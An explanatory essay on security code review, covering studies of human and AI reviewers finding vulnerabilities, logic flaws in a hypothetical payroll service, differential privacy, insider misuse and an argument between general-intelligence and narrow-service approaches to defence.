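Most reviewers are less skilled than Yee's and review worse code. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These included SQL injection, cross-site scripting, in which text from one visitor runs as code in another visitor's browser, and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send commands to a site where the visitor is logged in. Nobody found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between developers may have come from how willing they were to report a problem.

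All three kinds of vulnerability now have fixed remedies that web frameworks can apply automatically. For example, a framework can treat all text from visitors as plain text unless the programmer marks an exception. These remedies don't depend on the reviewer's experience.

In an online experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, were much more likely to notice that a program failed to check its input if the failure allowed a well-known attack. Telling them that there was a problem to find helped, but many still missed it when they could see no familiar attack. This suggests that much of a reviewer's apparent ability to imagine attacks comes from remembering known ones.

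### AI reviewers in 2026

AI systems can recall far more attacks than a person can. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they review code, using 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each model received the change, its description and the rest of the code, but no hint about the flaw, and got credit only if it explained the cause.

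The success rates of the eight models ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. The best four, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, each found about three quarters of the flaws and were statistically tied. Even between them, the eight models missed 23 flaws. If the best four had missed flaws independently, all four would have missed only about one of the 265:

265 × 0.25^4 ≈ 1

So the models tend to miss the same flaws, and adding reviewers helps less than their individual scores suggest.

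In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. For example, one change to Wasmtime, the WebAssembly runtime, altered how the program numbered its tables, but one unchanged piece of code still used the old numbers. A reviewer who only warned that an index might be out of range got no credit. Knowing the exact mechanism is important for repairing the flaw but matters less for deciding where to put a sandbox, because a sandbox around the right code can limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has diagnosed.

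Opus 5.5 also graded all the answers, including its own. Another Anthropic model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts on non-empty reports. The researchers checked 25 disagreements by hand and sided with Opus in 21. They also tried two harnesses, programs that direct a model through a security review. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered the success rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it reported nothing more often. Anthropic's Defending Code raised it by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but cost more and produced more reports for people to read.

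Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three models on confirmed vulnerabilities from their employer, Airbnb, including many authorisation flaws, which let users do or see things they shouldn't. GPT-5.5 did best at reviewing the code changes that had introduced the flaws, finding 57% of 40. Sonnet 4.6 did best at searching a whole repository for existing flaws, finding 69% of 49. The samples were small, so the margins are wide, at 42–72% and 56–81%. The researchers also improved the models' instructions automatically between rounds, which they warn can fit the instructions too closely to the test cases.

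They then read the records of how the models had worked and found that one company's models were better at working out what an attacker could do with an oddity in the code, while the other's read more files and searched more systematically for known patterns. Thinking like an attacker seems to help a reviewer, at least with code whose rules nobody has written down, but systematic searching also found flaws that the other approach missed.

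### When every instruction is allowed

Many of Airbnb's flaws were logic flaws, in which the code breaks no low-level rule but does something its security model forbids. Suppose a website asks for a password and then for a code from the user's phone:

```
if password_ok(user, password):
    start_session(user)
    ask_for_code(user)
```

If a program logs the user in before it asks for a two-factor code, somebody with a stolen password can ignore the request and open another page of the site. A memory-safe language, a sandbox and a perfect parser would all let this happen, because the program stays within its memory and reads only well-formed input.

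Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many logic flaws, including some that let people log in without a password or phone code and others that let strangers make themselves administrators. It also found mistakes in widely used cryptography libraries that let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private messages. In one case, the Linux kernel's designers had deliberately let ordinary programs see one of its memory addresses, even though they also intended to hide such addresses because they help attackers exploit other flaws.

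A model's claim to have found a memory error is easy to confirm, because a tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program when it touches memory it shouldn't. All 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier Anthropic model reported turned out to be real. No such tool exists for logic flaws in general. Running the attack on the login page shows that the program skips the code, but somebody still has to decide that it shouldn't. That judgment is easy for a login page but much harder for an unusual feature of a business program.

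Even the seriousness of a flaw depends on who judges it. Security contractors working for Anthropic gave exactly the same rating as the model on 89% of 198 reports, most of which probably concerned memory errors. Maintainers of open-source software have agreed with Claude's ratings much less often, perhaps because they know better how people use their programs.

### Why the code alone can't settle it

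The rule that a logic flaw breaks may be missing from everything the checker receives. This obstacle differs from the one in Rice's theorem, which limits how well an algorithm can check a known rule.

Suppose two companies run identical software that lets every employee look up every salary. One company publishes salaries internally on purpose, and the other considers them confidential. Under the formula Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend), only the second company has a vulnerability, because the software's actual behaviour is the same in both but the intended behaviour differs. A checker that examines only the code, even a human expert or a superintelligent AI, must give both companies the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them. A more intelligent checker can make a better guess about what the company wants, but somebody has to ask the company to find out whether the guess is right.

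A reviewer can often guess correctly what the programmer intended, because code contains hints. If 41 pages of a website check the user's identity and the 42nd doesn't, the programmer probably forgot. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it does, and that it understands, for example, that a login function should admit only authorised users. To do this, a model needs broad knowledge of software and its uses, but not a theory of any particular attacker.

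Cryptography is an exception, because its standards define most of the correct results precisely. Firefox has used cryptographic code with machine-checked proofs since 2017. Few business programs have comparable standards.

### A payroll service under attack

The remaining attacks are easier to compare when sorted by what a defender has to know to exclude them. For example, a payroll service pays 400 employees every month. Employees submit timesheets and read their payslips on a website, managers approve the hours, and payroll clerks maintain everyone's bank details.

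Fixed rules are enough to stop some attacks. A criminal might upload a timesheet that overflows a buffer, or enter a database command as a job title. A memory-safe language, a strict parser and database queries that keep commands apart from data will stop both attacks, even if the defender doesn't know that the program handles payroll.

Other attacks break a rule that applies to this particular program. The address of an employee's payslip ends in 1041, and when the employee changes it to 1042, a colleague's payslip appears. No general rule forbids this, because a page with a different number is often public. The specification has to supply one:

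show payslip p to user u only if u owns p or u is a payroll clerk

A tester can now try every kind of user on every page without thinking about motives. A designer can go further and give the code that shows payslips a capability that grants access only to the current user's payslips. The specification can still omit something. For example, "Pay every approved salary" allows the same salary to be paid twice, and researchers found this kind of omission in a verified system.

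Specifications also omit things because their owners never thought about them. Suppose the service shows managers the average salary in any department with at least five people. In March, a department of ten has an average of $4,100 a month. One person leaves, nobody else's pay changes, and in April the average for the other nine is $4,000. A manager can work out what the person who left was earning:

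10 × $4,100 − 9 × $4,000 = $5,000

The program met its specification, including the minimum of five people. The company would have objected, but nobody asked. A stricter minimum wouldn't help, since ten and nine are both well above five. Finding this attack takes some imagination, although the attacker only wants to learn a secret that the company already meant to protect.

In 2006, researchers addressed this kind of problem by defining differential privacy, a rule that limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any published result. A program can satisfy it by adding carefully calibrated random noise to the averages. The guarantee holds whatever else the reader knows, so the designer doesn't have to list the calculations somebody might try. But the noise makes the averages less accurate, and the company has to decide how much inaccuracy to accept.

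Finally, some attacks depend on what people do. For example, a criminal posing as an employee, Maria, writes to a payroll clerk and asks for her salary to go to a new account. The clerk, who is authorized to change bank details, believes the message and makes the change. The service then follows its specification exactly and sends Maria's salary to the criminal.

The company could train its clerks to recognise such messages. It could also add a rule that the service pays nothing into a new account until Maria has confirmed the change from her own login. Fooling the clerk would then not be enough to steal Maria's salary, so the criminal would have to deceive Maria. If she logs in with a security key, a fake website can't obtain a login that works on the real one, because the key's response is valid only for the address of the site that requested it. The criminal's next target is whoever replaces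 lost keys, and that person has to judge a stranger's identity.

| What the defender must know | Attack on the payroll service | What the defence needs a model of |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | A timesheet overflows a buffer | Neither payroll nor the attacker |
| The specification | An employee opens a colleague's payslip | Correct behaviour |
| The owner's unstated intent | A manager calculates a salary from two averages | Correct behaviour, but thinking like an attacker helps to uncover it |
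| The behaviour of people | A criminal poses as Maria | How people lie and make mistakes, unless a rule makes the lie useless |

We don't know how many real attacks belong in each row. We can't estimate this from Anthropic's list of flaws, because its researchers concentrated on memory errors, which are in the first row. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found that authorisation flaws were heavily over-represented at Airbnb and attribute this partly to how people discovered them. A company that writes its services in memory-safe languages would presumably find most of its problems below the first row.

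### Misuse of legitimate authority

An insider can do harm without exceeding their permissions. Suppose a payroll clerk adds an employee who doesn't exist, enters the clerk's own bank account and collects a salary every month. Each step is permitted because it is part of the clerk's job, but the company never meant to permit the combination. It can forbid this with a rule that whoever adds an employee may not approve that employee's first payment.

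Once a specification requires two clerks to sign for every new hire, a simple program can enforce the rule and stop any clerk who acts alone from inventing an employee. Two clerks who cooperate can still invent one, and the company would need some idea of how likely that is before asking for a third signature.

In other cases no rule about actions can separate use from misuse. Suppose a clerk opens a neighbour's payslip to answer a question about tax, and next month opens it again out of curiosity. A run-time monitor of the kind Schneider analysed can't distinguish the two visits, because they consist of the same steps and the clerk's reason isn't one of them. The company can add information, for instance by letting clerks open a payslip only while its owner has an unanswered question. A curious clerk can still get in by waiting for a question or inventing one.

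A company can also limit the damage without knowing who is dishonest. If the service pays at most one ordinary salary into a new account before a second person checks it, a clerk who invents an employee gets about $5,000 before having to get past that person. The limit works whether the clerk has turned criminal, is being blackmailed or has had their password stolen. It also delays some honest bonuses, which is one reason companies often set such limits too high.

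### The case for a general intelligence

Someone who thinks defence needs a general intelligence can accept everything above about fixed rules and still object that the rules cover only attacks people have already imagined. People wrote the two-signature rule because clerks had invented employees. Differential privacy came after researchers had shown how much one can learn from supposedly anonymous statistics. Spectre defeated programs that followed every rule their programmers knew, because nobody had thought of the processor's discarded work as something a program does. On this view, a defender who relies on structural constraints will always be vulnerable to the next new kind of attack.

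Attacks can also cross the boundaries between specialists. The payroll service, the help desk and the email system may each obey a sensible specification, yet a criminal may still use the email system to reset a login at the help desk, then use that login to redirect a salary. To prevent this, somebody has to work out what the three systems' permitted actions make possible in combination. There are too many combinations to examine one by one, so the reviewer faces the original problem of anticipating attacks on a larger scale.

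The tests of reviewers give this argument some support. Experts missed a bug in a very short program designed for easy review, and eight AI models together missed 23 of 265 flaws. Attackers can use general models too, and a model that combines knowledge of software, payroll and human weakness would seem to have an advantage over defenders who each know only one of these.

### The case for narrow services

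The opposing argument begins with who chooses the rules. Attackers choose what to try, but the owner decides what the system is supposed to do, and the owner's list is much shorter. Following the principle of fail-safe defaults, the payroll company can refuse every action that nobody needs. Suppose the service has five roles and 20 actions, and each action can apply to a person's own record, a subordinate's or anyone else's. The company has to answer

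5 × 20 × 3 = 300

questions about who may do what, and another 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 about which pairs of actions the same person may perform. No question requires an attacker, and a clerk's power to change their own salary comes up simply because it is on the list.

On Drexler's account of AI as a collection of bounded services, several systems could share this work. One could draft the specification from the company's documents and ask about the gaps. A second could check the code against it, and a third could generate thousands of odd but permitted sequences and show the owner their results. A fourth could hold unusual payments until a person confirms them. The third system might well produce the two averages, which would show the owner that a salary had leaked. None of these systems needs to pursue a goal across the whole company or predict what a criminal will do next.

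The services would still need broad knowledge. A system that asks sensible questions about payroll has to know something about tax, employment law and offices, so a developer would probably build it on a general language model. As with Drexler's services, somebody else could use such a model to attack. But a less capable model may be enough for much of the work, because the structure around it limits the harm its mistakes can do. The owner can reject a bad rule that the model drafts, and the checker can reject code that breaks a good rule.

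The owner is the weakest part of this approach. Four hundred and ninety questions are manageable once, but people who answer that many tend to stop thinking about them, and the company will change its payroll rules every year. The owner may also give an answer that sounds sensible but permits something terrible, as the minimum of five people did. It would help to run an occasional adversarial exercise where a person or a strong model looks for harmful results that the rules allow. The exercise could use the specification and a simulated company instead of live systems, and the defenders could turn each discovery into a rule that narrower programs enforce.

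How often such exercises are necessary depends on how quickly new kinds of attack appear, rather than new instances of old kinds. None of the tests of reviewers measured this. The tests also didn't separate knowledge of attackers from knowledge of what the code is for. Researchers could do so by giving one group of reviewers a precise specification but no information about attacks, giving another group a catalogue of attacks but no specification, and asking both to find the same logic flaws.
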